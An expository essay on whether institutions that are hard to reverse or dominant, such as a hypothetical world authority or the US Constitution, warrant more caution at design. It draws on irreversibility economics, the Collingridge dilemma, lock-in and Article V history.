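# Caution at the Design Stage and Later Correction in Irreversible or Dominant Institutions

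## The question and its terms

Some institutions are harder to correct than others once they are running. A city council that adopts a bad parking rule can repeal it the next year. Shopkeepers complain, the next town has a better rule to copy, and drivers who dislike the rule can park or live elsewhere. A world authority with no rival might keep an equally bad rule permanently. This contrast suggests an argument for taking more care in designing institutions that will be hard to change later. The main objection is that careful design can itself make errors harder to correct.

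Design-stage caution here means designers' efforts, before an arrangement takes effect, to make serious error less likely or less harmful. Later correction means repair after the arrangement has taken effect. It can come from inside, through amendment, courts or review, or from outside, through rivals, exit or intervention. Parking rules, for example, get a great deal of later correction, so people write them with less caution than they would a constitution.

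### Degrees of irreversibility

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out that every act is irreversible in a strict sense, because time runs one way. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. This strict sense covers holidays as well as extinctions, so it doesn't help in deciding where to be careful. Sunstein instead suggests a continuum based on what it would cost to reverse a loss. People can restore many lost forests at considerable expense, but they cannot bring back those killed by air pollution.

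Environmental scientists often use the word "irreversible" without defining it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 articles that used the idea substantively and found that about three quarters gave no explicit definition. They distinguish a categorical sense, in which no return is possible (extinction is the usual example), from a relative sense, which depends on the timescale that matters to people. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the relative sense in its latest glossary, where a disturbed state is irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer. Buhr and colleagues also cite ecologists who say that reversibility often depends on costs and public support.

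Irreversibility in institutions is nearly always a matter of degree, since no law of nature prevents people from repealing even a constitution. How irreversible an institution is depends on how much effort and money reversing it would take, how long that would take, and how likely anyone is to do it. Likelihood is a separate factor because reversal can be unlikely even when it would be quick and easy. For example, the members of a treaty might be able to delete a rule in an afternoon by unanimous vote, but if one member profits from the rule, they probably will not.

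Irreversibility is a reason for special caution only when a change does significant harm, which irreversibility then amplifies. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein notes, but nobody proposes special precautions against it.

### Singletons, and why dominance weakens correction

The extreme case is what Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it would effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a single moral code that everyone had reason to enforce on everyone else. It could contain a great variety of people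 and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. A world government would not be a singleton, however, if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

Bostrom holds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. It could stop arms races, prevent a wasteful scramble to colonise space, and keep one state or clique from using a technological lead to harm everyone else. But if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. A failing state's neighbours may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants, pass on their inventions, or serve as a model for its reformers, whereas a bad singleton would have no neighbours to do any of this.

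No singleton has yet existed, so much of the evidence has to come from historical near-singleton arrangements. These are institutions so dominant in their own domain that rivals, exit and outside pressure can barely correct them.

Even a good amendment clause cannot by itself make up for a lack of neighbouring societies, because somebody still has to notice that a rule is bad and press for change hard enough to win. Outsiders have often supplied both the comparison that exposes a bad rule and the pressure to change it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, an essay from a libertarian think tank, credits the example of the West with an important role in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites a related argument by the economist Bryan Caplan, that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system when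 they saw richer and happier societies abroad. People living under a rule that holds everywhere cannot make such a comparison.

Voters have little reason to study policy closely, because one vote almost never decides an election. But a person who emigrates chooses which government to live under, and so has good reason to learn about it first. Governments that compete for workers and investment are also worse off when people leave. The Cato Institute essay rests much of its case on exit, since a world state would leave people nowhere to emigrate to.

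Outside force can also end an institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only twelve years because Germany lost a war. Their other example is the Aztec empire, which fell to Spanish conquistadors and their local allies after about a century. The Aztec case is a reason to be wary of outside enforcers, because conquest removes institutions whether or not they deserve it, and the resulting change is only sometimes a correction.

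Dominance may also weaken an institution's ability to correct itself. *Will World Government Rot?* suggests that when large political systems face less external competition, they are freer to turn to internal conflict and rent seeking (the pursuit of income through political favour), and their governing bodies are freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves. The essay compares such systems to old software, whose parts grow so interdependent that each further change takes more work. This is only a hypothesis, as the essay leaves open whether global governance is more like ageing software or like open industries that keep renewing themselves.

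The Cato Institute essay concedes that citizens of a democratic world state could still vote out their rulers, that a federal structure might preserve some competition, and that internal migration might become easier. Bostrom adds that a good singleton could maintain different societies within itself. The Cato essay answers that federal limits tend to give way in crises and that small risks accumulate. If a world democracy had a 1 percent chance each year of falling into dictatorship, its chance of falling within a century would be about 63 percent (the essay prints 37 percent, which is the chance of escaping). The 1 percent is only illustrative, but the accumulated risk matters more where no outsider can reverse the fall.

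By definition, nothing outside a singleton can correct it. How far correction from inside could replace outside correction is an open question, and the answer surely depends on how the founders design the singleton.

### Lock-in

Irreversibility concerns whether a particular change can be undone, while lock-in concerns how many futures remain open. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertainty afterwards, with far fewer outcomes keeping a non-trivial probability. Human extinction is one example. Another is a world in which independent groups have sent colonists off in different directions, making global coordination permanently impossible.

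The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, as a condition in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it requires a decision about whose options count. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI, gives the example of rulers who keep shaping society in a certain way indefinitely, though they could change course at any time. An "impossible to change" test would miss these rulers, who are among the cases that worry people most. It would also miss an institution whose rules permit amendment but whose leaders never want any.

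The probabilistic definition has its own drawbacks. Forethought calls it the best available but finds no sharp line between lock-in and other ways early events shape later ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled views of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument. The definition also does not imply that lock-in is bad. They think it might be good to enshrine some basic human rights for a very long time, and they find some appeal in an institution that could be changed only by a few endorsed processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

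They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work as well as capable humans, which they think could make institutions far more durable than any so far. But one of their observations applies to institutions generally. A dominant institution need not be very stable at the start, because its leaders can make it more stable gradually, and there may be no sharp moment at which its course becomes impossible to change. If so, the design stage may have no clear end either, and founders who expect to fix things later may find that they no longer can.

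### The argument

The case for extra care at the design stage can be set out in steps using these terms. In the first step, "entrenchment" means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules.

1. Some institutions, because they are entrenched or because they dominate their domain, are much harder to reverse than ordinary ones. (Empirical)
2. People who design institutions make serious errors that they do not notice at the time. (Empirical)
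3. In institutions that are hard to reverse, later correction repairs fewer of these errors and takes longer to do it. (Empirical)
4. Effort at the design stage can make serious errors rarer or less harmful at a bearable cost. (Empirical)
5. The harder a harm will be to repair, the more it is worth spending to prevent it. (Normative)

Designers of institutions that are hard to reverse should be more cautious at the design stage than designers of ordinary ones, and should leave wider safety margins, meaning protection beyond what expected conditions require.

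The normative premise has a respectable history in environmental law. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues that regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. Economists call the worth of that flexibility option value. Sunstein also applies the idea to marriage. Where law or custom makes divorce difficult, people considering marriage will do far more to keep their options open beforehand than they would if divorce were easy.

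He adds an important qualification that every option may carry irreversible losses. Cutting back fossil fuels to limit climate change may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has lasting risks of its own, and the money spent on new equipment can't be recovered. Similarly, declining to create a world authority could be as final as creating a bad one, if the authority would have stopped an arms race that ends in war. The conclusion above is therefore only that such designers should take more care than others. It leaves open how much more care they should take, and whether they should build the institution at all.

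### The Collingridge dilemma

The claim that design effort can prevent serious errors is the empirical premise most open to challenge, because designers work when they know least. In *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge (1980) described this difficulty for new machines and industries. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to say what control it needs. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become slow and expensive. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." In 1908, for example, it would have been simple to change the design and use of the motor car, but nobody could have predicted its effect on city air.

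Collingridge concluded that people should make decisions that remain easy to correct, rather than try to predict better. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists some of his recommendations: keep several options open, prefer systems whose performance suffers little from a mistake, keep the cost of applying a remedy low, and move in small steps. He even said that people should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally. This is awkward advice for the founders of a dominant institution, since it may imply that they should not start.

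Designers have done better since 1980 than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the tension between knowledge and control is real and widespread but not disabling. Its most relevant cases are civil aviation and nuclear power, where nobody could fully calculate the risks in advance. Engineers built several redundant layers of protection into equipment, procedures and training so that one failure would not cause a catastrophe. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Chernobyl, which had a dangerous design and was operated recklessly, killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, with about 4,000 later cancer deaths projected. The practice of building safeguards into AI systems before release can be compared with these cases.

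So designers can guard against failures that they cannot predict in detail. The analogy with institutions is weaker in one respect, though, because there would be only one world authority. Airlines and reactor operators have many aircraft and plants, and they learn from small failures in one how to protect the rest.

### Three things called caution

"Caution" can mean adding safety margins, building in ways to make corrections later, or delaying the decision. These three can conflict, and the outcomes of the historical cases depended on which one the founders chose.

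A safety margin in an institution might be a supermajority rule or a duplicated control, such as a requirement that two separate bodies approve the use of force. These margins guard against bad decisions after the founding. One objection is that such caution can entrench errors, because a rule that makes a harmful amendment hard to pass makes a repair just as hard. Collingridge described a similar trap in energy planning, which he called the hedging circle. Planners who fear shortages assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises as forecast, and the system looks justified. Genus and Stirling explain that the planners considered the harm of too little supply, which made expansion look safer than a decentralised system or better efficiency.

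Means of later correction include amendment procedures, courts with power to strike rules down, and reauthorization clauses, under which a law or institution ends unless the members approve it again. They suit designers who expect to make mistakes but don't know which ones. Their weakness is that they can make safeguards as easy to remove as mistakes, and a faction that gains power for a year may use them to block all later changes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow for this when they say that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from locking in. Founders can combine caution at the design stage with later correction by entrenching a few protections along with the procedure for changing everything else, but they have to choose those protections while they still know little.

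Delay leaves the present arrangement in place while people try to learn more. Sunstein thinks it makes sense only if very little is lost by waiting, and for a proposed institution that loss depends on how bad things are without it. The case for delay also depends on whether people learn anything by waiting. Study and small trials may turn up some errors. But if Collingridge was right, many of the consequences that matter appear only once an arrangement is in wide use, so founders who wait ten years to learn about them may learn little.

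## An economic model of choices that cannot be undone

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers natural land that could never be restored once developed. It shows that planners who expect to learn more about the land's value have a reason to delay development, even if they are indifferent to risk and look only at average outcomes. The economist Claude Henry reached the same result in a similar analysis published that year.

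### Waiting to learn

Suppose that developed land earns 6 in each of two periods. Preserved land earns 4 in the first period and either 12 or nothing in the second, with equal chance. It might earn 12 because a plant there turns out to be medically useful. The planner learns the second-period value before that period starts and can then develop the preserved land, but development cannot be undone.

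| Choice | First period | Second period, if the land proves valuable | Second period, if it does not | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Commit to preservation | 4 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| Preserve now, decide later | 4 | 12 | 6 | 13 |

A conventional cost-benefit study would compare the two commitments and recommend development, by 12 to 10. Keeping the choice open is better than either. It yields 2 less than immediate development in the first period, but 6 more in the second if the land proves valuable. That happens half the time, so the average gain is 3 and the net gain is 1. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls the 2 that the planner gives up in the first period a premium for flexibility.

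The option value is 3, the difference between preserving with the choice open (13) and committing to preservation (10). Both plans preserve the land at first, so the difference arises only later. If the preserved land proves worthless, a planner who is still free to choose can develop it and earn 6 instead of nothing. Option value in this sense is never negative, because the planner can always ignore new information.

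Some economists would put the figure at 1. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, subtracts the better of the two commitments, which here is development at 12. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes the environmental economists' concept from a related one in the literature on business investment, whose similar name causes a good deal of confusion. The planner's decision is the same with either figure, as long as nobody adds 3 to a total that already includes it.

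Developing at once can be the best choice even when the option value is positive. If development earned 7 per period, keeping the choice open would be worth 13.5, compared with 10 for committing to preservation, but developing at once would yield 14. In this example, the prospect of learning changes the decision only when development earns between 5 and about 6.67 per period. Below 5, the planner would preserve the land even without that prospect, and above about 6.67, waiting loses more income than the information is worth.

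The value of waiting also depends on whether the planner learns anything. Suppose the answer arrives in time with probability *r*. If it does not, developing and preserving are each worth 6 on average in the second period, so waiting is worth 10 + 3*r* overall. That exceeds 12 only if *r* is above two thirds.

In the standard model, information arrives with time, whatever the planner does. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier considers a case where people learn only by making the irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms. He shows that the reason for holding back can then disappear. If Collingridge was right about new technologies, founders of institutions may also often be able to learn only by committing.

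Evidence on the size of option values in practice is limited. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. By contrast, Corrigan and colleagues found a large option value in a survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa. They estimated that the value people placed on waiting a year to learn more was over 75 percent of what they would pay on average for the improvements. The survey covered only 158 people, and answers about a lake are weak evidence about constitutions. The chapter gives no comparable estimate for a political institution.

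### Why option value does not by itself support heavier safeguards

The land example supports delay and flexibility. It does not support other forms of caution about irreversible steps, such as supermajority rules and duplicated controls, because nothing in the example corresponds to them. The planner can choose only whether and when to commit, and cannot make development safer by spending more on its design.

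Some safeguards would destroy the option value. Suppose the planner preserves the land and adds a rule that nine tenths of voters must approve any future development, to protect it from hasty developers. If that many voters will never agree, the land stays preserved even after it proves worthless. The planner has then committed to preservation in practice, and gets 10 instead of 13.

Flexibility can substitute for delay. Suppose instead that developed land could be restored immediately at a cost of *k*. A planner who develops at once earns 6 in the first period. In the second, the planner either keeps the development or, if the land proves valuable, pays *k* and receives 12. If *k* is below 6, restoring is worthwhile in that case, and the plan is worth 15 − *k*/2 on average. This is better than waiting if *k* is below 4. Founders face a similar choice between postponing an institution and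 adopting an interim arrangement with a stated date or procedure for its replacement. If the arrangement will be easy enough to replace, they can have its benefits now and still act on what they learn. But they have to judge the difficulty of replacing it correctly, and a dominant institution may gain the power to make replacement harder.

### An illustrative model for safeguards

Arguing for safety margins requires a different model, in which designers can make errors less likely. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real institution.

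Let *p* be the probability that an institution contains a serious error, and *c* the probability that somebody corrects the error once it exists. An error costs 100 if it stands and 10 if somebody corrects it, because even a corrected error does some damage first. The expected cost of each error is then

10*c* + 100(1 − *c*) = 100 − 90*c*,

and the expected loss from the institution is *p* times that amount.

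In an ordinary institution, with *c* at 0.9, each error costs 19 on average. In an institution that is hard to correct, with *c* at 0.1, it costs 91. Preventing an error is worth nearly five times as much in the second institution, although the errors themselves are no worse. Suppose that extra design work would cut *p* from 0.2 to 0.15 and would cost 2. It would save the ordinary institution 0.95 and the second institution 4.55, so only the second should do it.

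This numerical version of the main argument assumes that an uncorrected error is equally harmful in both institutions. That probably understates the difference, since an error in a world authority would reach everyone. This version also assumes that designers know how to reduce *p*. If they are as ignorant as Collingridge thought, they may spend the 2 without reducing *p*.

Designers can also put the effort into raising *c*. For an institution with *p* at 0.2 and *c* at 0.5, the expected loss is 11. Cutting *p* to 0.15 lowers the expected loss by 2.75, and raising *c* to 0.65 lowers it by 2.7. So a low chance of correction is not automatically a reason to concentrate on prevention. Building a better court or a regular review may take less effort, unless correction fails because the institution is dominant and no court could make up for that.

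### Safeguards that make correction harder

The main objection to cautious design also fits this model. Again, *p* starts at 0.2 and *c* at 0.5, giving an expected loss of 11. The designers add a safeguard, perhaps a high threshold for amendments, that cuts *p* to 0.15. But it also obstructs repairs, so *c* falls to 0.1. The expected loss rises to 0.15 × 91, or 13.65. The institution makes fewer errors but is worse off because most of them are now permanent.

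The safeguard reduces the loss only if *p* falls below 11/91, or about 0.121. It has to prevent roughly 40 percent of errors just to make up for the corrections that it blocks, and more than that if it has costs of its own. In general, with *p*′ and *c*′ for the values after the designers add the safeguard, it pays when

*p*′/*p* < (100 − 90*c*) / (100 − 90*c*′).

This condition may be hard to meet with a high amendment threshold, which can stop harmful changes made later but does nothing about mistakes already in the founding text. If half of the original 0.2 comes from founding mistakes, the threshold would have to prevent about four fifths of the harmful changes to bring the total down to 0.121.

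The objection is weaker where correction hardly works anyway. If a safeguard reduces *c* from 0.1 to zero, the cost of an error rises only from 91 to 100, and the safeguard is worthwhile if it prevents more than 9 percent of errors. If it reduces *c* from 0.9 to 0.5, it has to prevent about 65 percent of them. So entrenchment does the most damage in institutions that people would otherwise correct well. A singleton may be one of these, since its inside correction may work well, so entrenching it could still do substantial damage. A founder who assumes that *c* is already near zero may bring it there by entrenching the institution.

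The model leaves out one important benefit of entrenchment, which is that it can block harmful amendments. The model treats every correction as an improvement, but an amendment that its supporters call a correction may remove a protection that was working. A fuller model would need a separate probability that an amendment is harmful. Anyone estimating that probability would have to decide which amendments were harmful, and people who disagree about the institution will disagree about that too.

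### Caution can be irreversible too

The 1974 example has only one irreversible choice, development, so it makes preservation look like the cautious side. In many real decisions, both sides involve something irreversible. Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) examines this problem for pollutants that accumulate, such as greenhouse gases. People who are unsure how harmful a gas is may want to emit less now, in case the damage is permanent. But they may also want to spend less on pollution control now, because they cannot recover the money if the gas turns out to be fairly harmless.

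Which consideration is stronger depends on which restriction is likely to bind, that is, to stop people from doing what they later want to do. Accumulated gas restricts people only if they may one day want to reduce the stock faster than it decays naturally. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) finds that irreversible climate change gives early action an option value as long as there is some chance that people will want this, while irreversible investment in cutting emissions counts against early action. Kolstad's model includes a restriction on investment, under which people cannot cut emissions by less in one period than they did in the period before. With that restriction, the prospect of learning can make weaker action better at first.

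Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* contrasts the "sunk costs" of a regulation with the "sunk benefits" of avoiding damage. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, likewise weighs the risk of having to speed up emission cuts later against the risk of having been too cautious.

Irreversibility justifies neither a strong nor a weak climate policy until somebody has compared the losses on both sides. One way to reduce both losses is to make the cautious policy easier to end. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, which models the climate and the economy together, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

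Founders of institutions face sunk costs of this kind when they grant powers for safety. A member given a veto as protection against abuse will probably refuse to give it up, even if abuse never becomes likely, and the founders cannot take it back without that member's consent. Declining to found an institution can also be irreversible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on an online forum, points out that delay usually loses some benefits and sometimes misses the only opportunity to act. For instance, rival powers may agree to share control only while neither knows which will come out ahead.

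To include this risk in the land example, let *w* be the chance that nobody is still willing to build by the second period. Keeping the choice open is then worth 13 − 3*w*, because a planner who finds the land worthless may no longer be able to develop it. If *w* exceeds one third, developing immediately is better.

### When the prospect of learning does not favour caution

The irreversibility effect is the tendency to hold back from irreversible choices when more information is expected. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, examined how generally this effect holds by comparing decision makers who face the same uncertainty today but expect different amounts of information before their next decision. He counted one source of information as better than another only if every possible user would do at least as well with it.

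Epstein confirmed that, when a choice is all-or-nothing and fixes everything afterwards, expecting better information never makes the irreversible option more attractive. He also found that a planner who can turn any share of a stretch of farmland into highway, but cannot turn it back, paves less at first when better information is coming. This second result assumes that the benefits of the two periods add up, and that farms and highways both bring diminishing returns.

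The effect is less dependable in his example of saving. Spending is irreversible in a way, because money spent today is gone. People who will soon know more about investment returns have a reason to save more now, since they will be able to use their savings better. But because they will invest better, they can also expect a more comfortable future, which is a reason to spend more now.

Which of the two reasons is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. For wealth *w* and a utility function *u*, it is −*wu*″(*w*)/*u*′(*w*). At a value of 1, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of welfare, and the two reasons cancel. The prospect of better information increases saving when the value is below 1 and reduces it when the value is above 1. Epstein assumed that this measure is the same at every level of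 wealth. He found a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machinery before it knows the price of its product, where the effect of better information depends on the firm's technology.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether better scientific evidence in the future should make people consume less now. They considered substances such as greenhouse gases and asbestos, whose harm depends on accumulated exposure. In their model, people consume *c*₁ in the first period and *c*₂ in the second, and a fraction δ of the first amount remains harmful. The total damage is *x*(δ*c*₁ + *c*₂), where *x* is how toxic the substance turns out to be. People receive some evidence about *x* before choosing *c*₂.

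Better evidence again has two effects. It lets people choose the second amount more wisely, which raises their expected consumption and gives them less reason to worry. It also makes their future exposure more variable, because they will consume a lot after good news and little after bad news, and that variability is a reason to keep a reserve. The strength of the second effect depends on prudence, the economists' term for how strongly people save against a riskier future. For a utility function *v*, absolute prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″, and absolute risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′.

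Gollier and his coauthors found that the prospect of better evidence justifies more caution now only if absolute prudence exceeds twice absolute risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is constant, it must be below 1, the same threshold as in Epstein's saving example. The condition is sufficient when the risk is small, when the toxicity has only two possible values, or when utility belongs to a standard family in which the inverse of absolute risk aversion is linear in consumption. Outside these cases, one can construct examples in which better evidence increases current consumption and others in which it reduces it.

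It is unclear whether people meet the condition. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100, and that explaining why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds would require a value of about 30. At values that high, the prospect of learning would be a reason for less caution today.

The paper then adds irreversibility by assuming that nobody can remove the substance faster than it decays. When the condition on prudence holds, this strengthens the case for caution. In one numerical example, relative risk aversion is 0.5 and future evidence will shift the probability of severe damage from 50% to either 70% or 30%. The prospect of this evidence lowers optimal first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the irreversibility restriction, and from 10 to below 2 with it. With relative risk aversion of 2, the two effects conflict, and better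 evidence reduces consumption at some levels and increases it at others. The paper also mentions a standard model of global warming, by Ulph and Ulph, in which irreversibility can make larger emissions now optimal.

These results undermine the inference that people should be more careful now because more will be known later. They do not show that uncertain dangers deserve little caution, since the cases compared start with the same danger and the same uncertainty and differ only in how much people will learn. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to preserve more flexibility under greater uncertainty agrees with the irreversibility effect but has a weak economic basis overall, because other effects are also present.

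*The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) argues that the effect holds more widely than most of the literature recognises, including in some problems where the total benefit is not simply the sum of each period's benefits. The effect still fails when people are very unwilling to move consumption from one period to another.

The case for waiting is clearest when founders face a single yes-or-no decision about something permanent, expect to learn more whether or not they go ahead, and lose little by waiting. But an institution's power is a matter of degree, and the early choice may affect people's welfare for a long time even if a later government changes the rules. An authority that starts out too weak may leave weapons or debts that a stronger one has to deal with. For decisions like that, the theory gives no general reason to start small just because more information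 is coming. Founders have to estimate how much harm each kind of mistake would do and who could repair it.

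## The United States Constitution and rules that are hard to amend

The delegates who drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 had lived under a charter that was too hard to amend. The Articles of Confederation, the country's first charter, required Congress and every state legislature to agree to any amendment. *Amending the Constitution* (2022), part of the official legal commentary Constitution Annotated, notes that attempts to let Congress levy import duties failed under this rule. Charles Pinckney, a delegate from South Carolina, complained that eleven states had agreed to some of Congress's measures and twelve to others, but none had taken effect.

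Congress had asked the delegates only to revise the Articles. They instead wrote a replacement that would take effect once nine of the thirteen states accepted it. The unanimity rule gave every state a veto over amendments, but it did not preserve the Articles, because reformers who could not satisfy the rule bypassed it.

### What Article V requires

Amending the Constitution under Article V takes two steps, proposal and ratification. Two thirds of the members present in each house of Congress can propose an amendment, or two thirds of the state legislatures can require Congress to call a convention to propose amendments. Three quarters of the states must then ratify the proposal, through their legislatures or through special conventions, whichever Congress chooses. With fifty states, 38 must ratify, so 13 can block an amendment.

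An early draft let only the states start the amendment process. Alexander Hamilton objected that Congress would notice problems before the states did. George Mason worried instead that Congress would abuse its power and then refuse to propose any limit on it. The final text met both objections by letting either Congress or the states start the process. The states have never used their route, but it is an unusual safeguard because it makes correction easier.

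Roger Sherman of Connecticut wanted amendments to require the consent of every state, and James Wilson moved to lower the requirement to three quarters. The delegates meant this margin to stop a temporary majority from rewriting the terms on which the states had joined. It also protected any mistakes in those terms. James Madison, defending the result in *The Federalist*, wrote that it avoided both excessive ease and the "extreme difficulty, which might perpetuate its discovered faults". Hamilton was less comfortable with high thresholds in general. He wrote that people who require many votes for any act feel safe because nothing improper is likely to pass, and they forget how much good the requirement may prevent.

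Two provisos barred even these majorities from making certain amendments. Until 1808, no amendment could change the clauses that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves and from levying certain taxes on land or slaves. John Rutledge of South Carolina and other southern delegates insisted on this to stop a northern majority from ending the trade early by amendment. The protection preserved the trade for two decades, until Congress banned the import of slaves from 1 January 1808, the first day it could.

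The other proviso, which has no end date, says that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. Sherman feared that three quarters of the states might combine to abolish the smaller ones or strip them of their equality. The convention voted down a broader version of his proposal, and he responded by moving to delete Article V. Gouverneur Morris then offered the present wording, and the delegates accepted it without debate.

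In the 1790 census, Virginia, the largest state, had about 748,000 people, two fifths of them enslaved. That was nearly 13 times the population of Delaware, the smallest, which had about 59,000. In the 2020 census, California had about 39.5 million people, nearly 69 times Wyoming's population of about 577,000. The delegates could not have foreseen this, and they had entrenched equal representation in the Senate, the rule whose effects depended most on where people would later live. Some scholars have suggested repealing the proviso that protects this rule and then changing the Senate, but Constitution Annotated concludes that this would still violate the text's plain words.

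Each proviso was a guarantee to a group that might otherwise have refused to join, not a safety margin against unknown errors. The founders may have had no better choice, since a looser union or none at all would have had its own drawbacks. But a group's bargaining power in 1787 is poor evidence that its favoured rule deserved more protection than the rest of the Constitution.

During the ratification debates, the Constitution's opponents wanted changes made before the states approved it, because they expected Article V to make later amendments too difficult. Supporters called this premature. The opponents' prediction was wrong at first, as the states ratified the ten amendments of the Bill of Rights by the end of 1791. But pressure from the opponents was a large part of why Congress acted so quickly.

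### Jefferson and Madison on expiry

Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, thought that no amendment rule would be enough. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, his letter of 6 September 1789, he argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He reasoned that the earth belongs to the living and that one generation is to the next as one independent nation is to another, so it cannot oblige its successors to honour its debts or laws. Journal of the American Revolution's *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (2025) sets this letter beside Madison's reply of 4 February 1790.

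Jefferson used French mortality tables to calculate how long a generation's authority lasts. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. By his reasoning, every constitution and law would expire at that point. Liberty Fund's *Thomas Jefferson on whether the American Constitution is binding* reprints the passage in which he calls enforcing them any longer "an act of force and not of right".

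The argument from generations has a serious flaw, because people are born continuously. Someone who comes of age the day after a constitution takes effect has never agreed to it. Nineteen years is only the point by which half of the original adults have died, and with modern life expectancy it would come much later. Madison went further, arguing that if only express consent binds people, every newcomer must give it separately, and even majority rule loses its basis, because newcomers never agreed to that either.

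Madison's solution was tacit consent, the idea that people accept the existing laws if they do not positively object. This argument is also weak where the rules make objection ineffective. A majority that wants an amendment but lacks two thirds of Congress has not consented to the existing rules by failing to change them, and enslaved people had no lawful way to object.

Jefferson had a better argument, which does not depend on generations. He argued that the power to repeal a law would leave people as free as an expiry date only if a majority could always get its way fairly. He thought no government worked like that, because representation is unequal, factions capture legislatures, and bribes and private interests get in the way. An expiry date puts the burden of winning a vote on those who want to keep a law instead of those who want to end it. Advocates of reauthorization clauses for new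 world institutions rely on the same reasoning.

Madison's practical objections were stronger than his theory of consent. If the parties could not agree on a renewal in time, the country would have no government. Frequent replacement would deprive a constitution of the respect that comes with age, which he thought even a good government needs. Each renewal would also stir up factions. As an expiry date approached, property would lose value because nobody could be sure the law would still protect it, and shrewd people would profit at the expense of the rest. Some debts, such as those from a war of independence, benefit later generations, who can fairly help to pay them.

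The worry about property applies mainly to Jefferson's plan for all laws to expire. A country could let a government agency expire without putting land titles in doubt. The danger of a gap in government is harder to avoid when a constitution expires, and it gives power to anyone who can block renewal. If renewal needed a two-thirds vote, just over a third of the voters could demand concessions by threatening to let the whole constitution lapse, including protections that nearly everybody wanted.

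Some American states have adopted a milder version of Jefferson's idea. New York, for example, asks its voters every twenty years whether to call a constitutional convention, and the existing constitution stays in force if they refuse. This avoids the gap between constitutions that Madison feared, and reformers don't have to work to get the question onto the ballot. But it doesn't shift the burden as Jefferson wanted, because people who want change still have to win the vote, and voters usually say no.

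### How correction came in practice

Congress has proposed 33 amendments under Article V, and the states have ratified 27. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* counts about 12,000 attempts, a success rate of around 0.2 percent. That rate overstates the difficulty, since members of Congress introduce many amendments they don't expect to succeed. Still, nearly all proposals fail in Congress, and only six have failed in the states. The ratification threshold may stop more than those six, because Congress has little reason to propose what the states would reject.

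Some corrections went well, including the repeal of Prohibition. The Eighteenth Amendment introduced the national ban on alcohol in 1919, and the Twenty-First repealed it in 1933. Congress chose to have state conventions ratify the repeal, the only time it has done so. Constitution Annotated suggests that one reason was to bypass the temperance lobby, which was still powerful in state legislatures. Using conventions thus helped a majority correct a mistake that an organised minority might have kept in place.

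Slavery was much harder to correct. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states allowed it. If all 15 had refused to ratify an abolition amendment, 45 free states would have had to approve it to reach the required three-fourths, more than the entire Union then contained. Even with today's fifty states, 15 refusals would defeat it. Listening to America points out that the Constitution gained no amendments from 1804 to 1865. Between 1790 and 1860, the enslaved population rose from about 700,000 to nearly 4 million.

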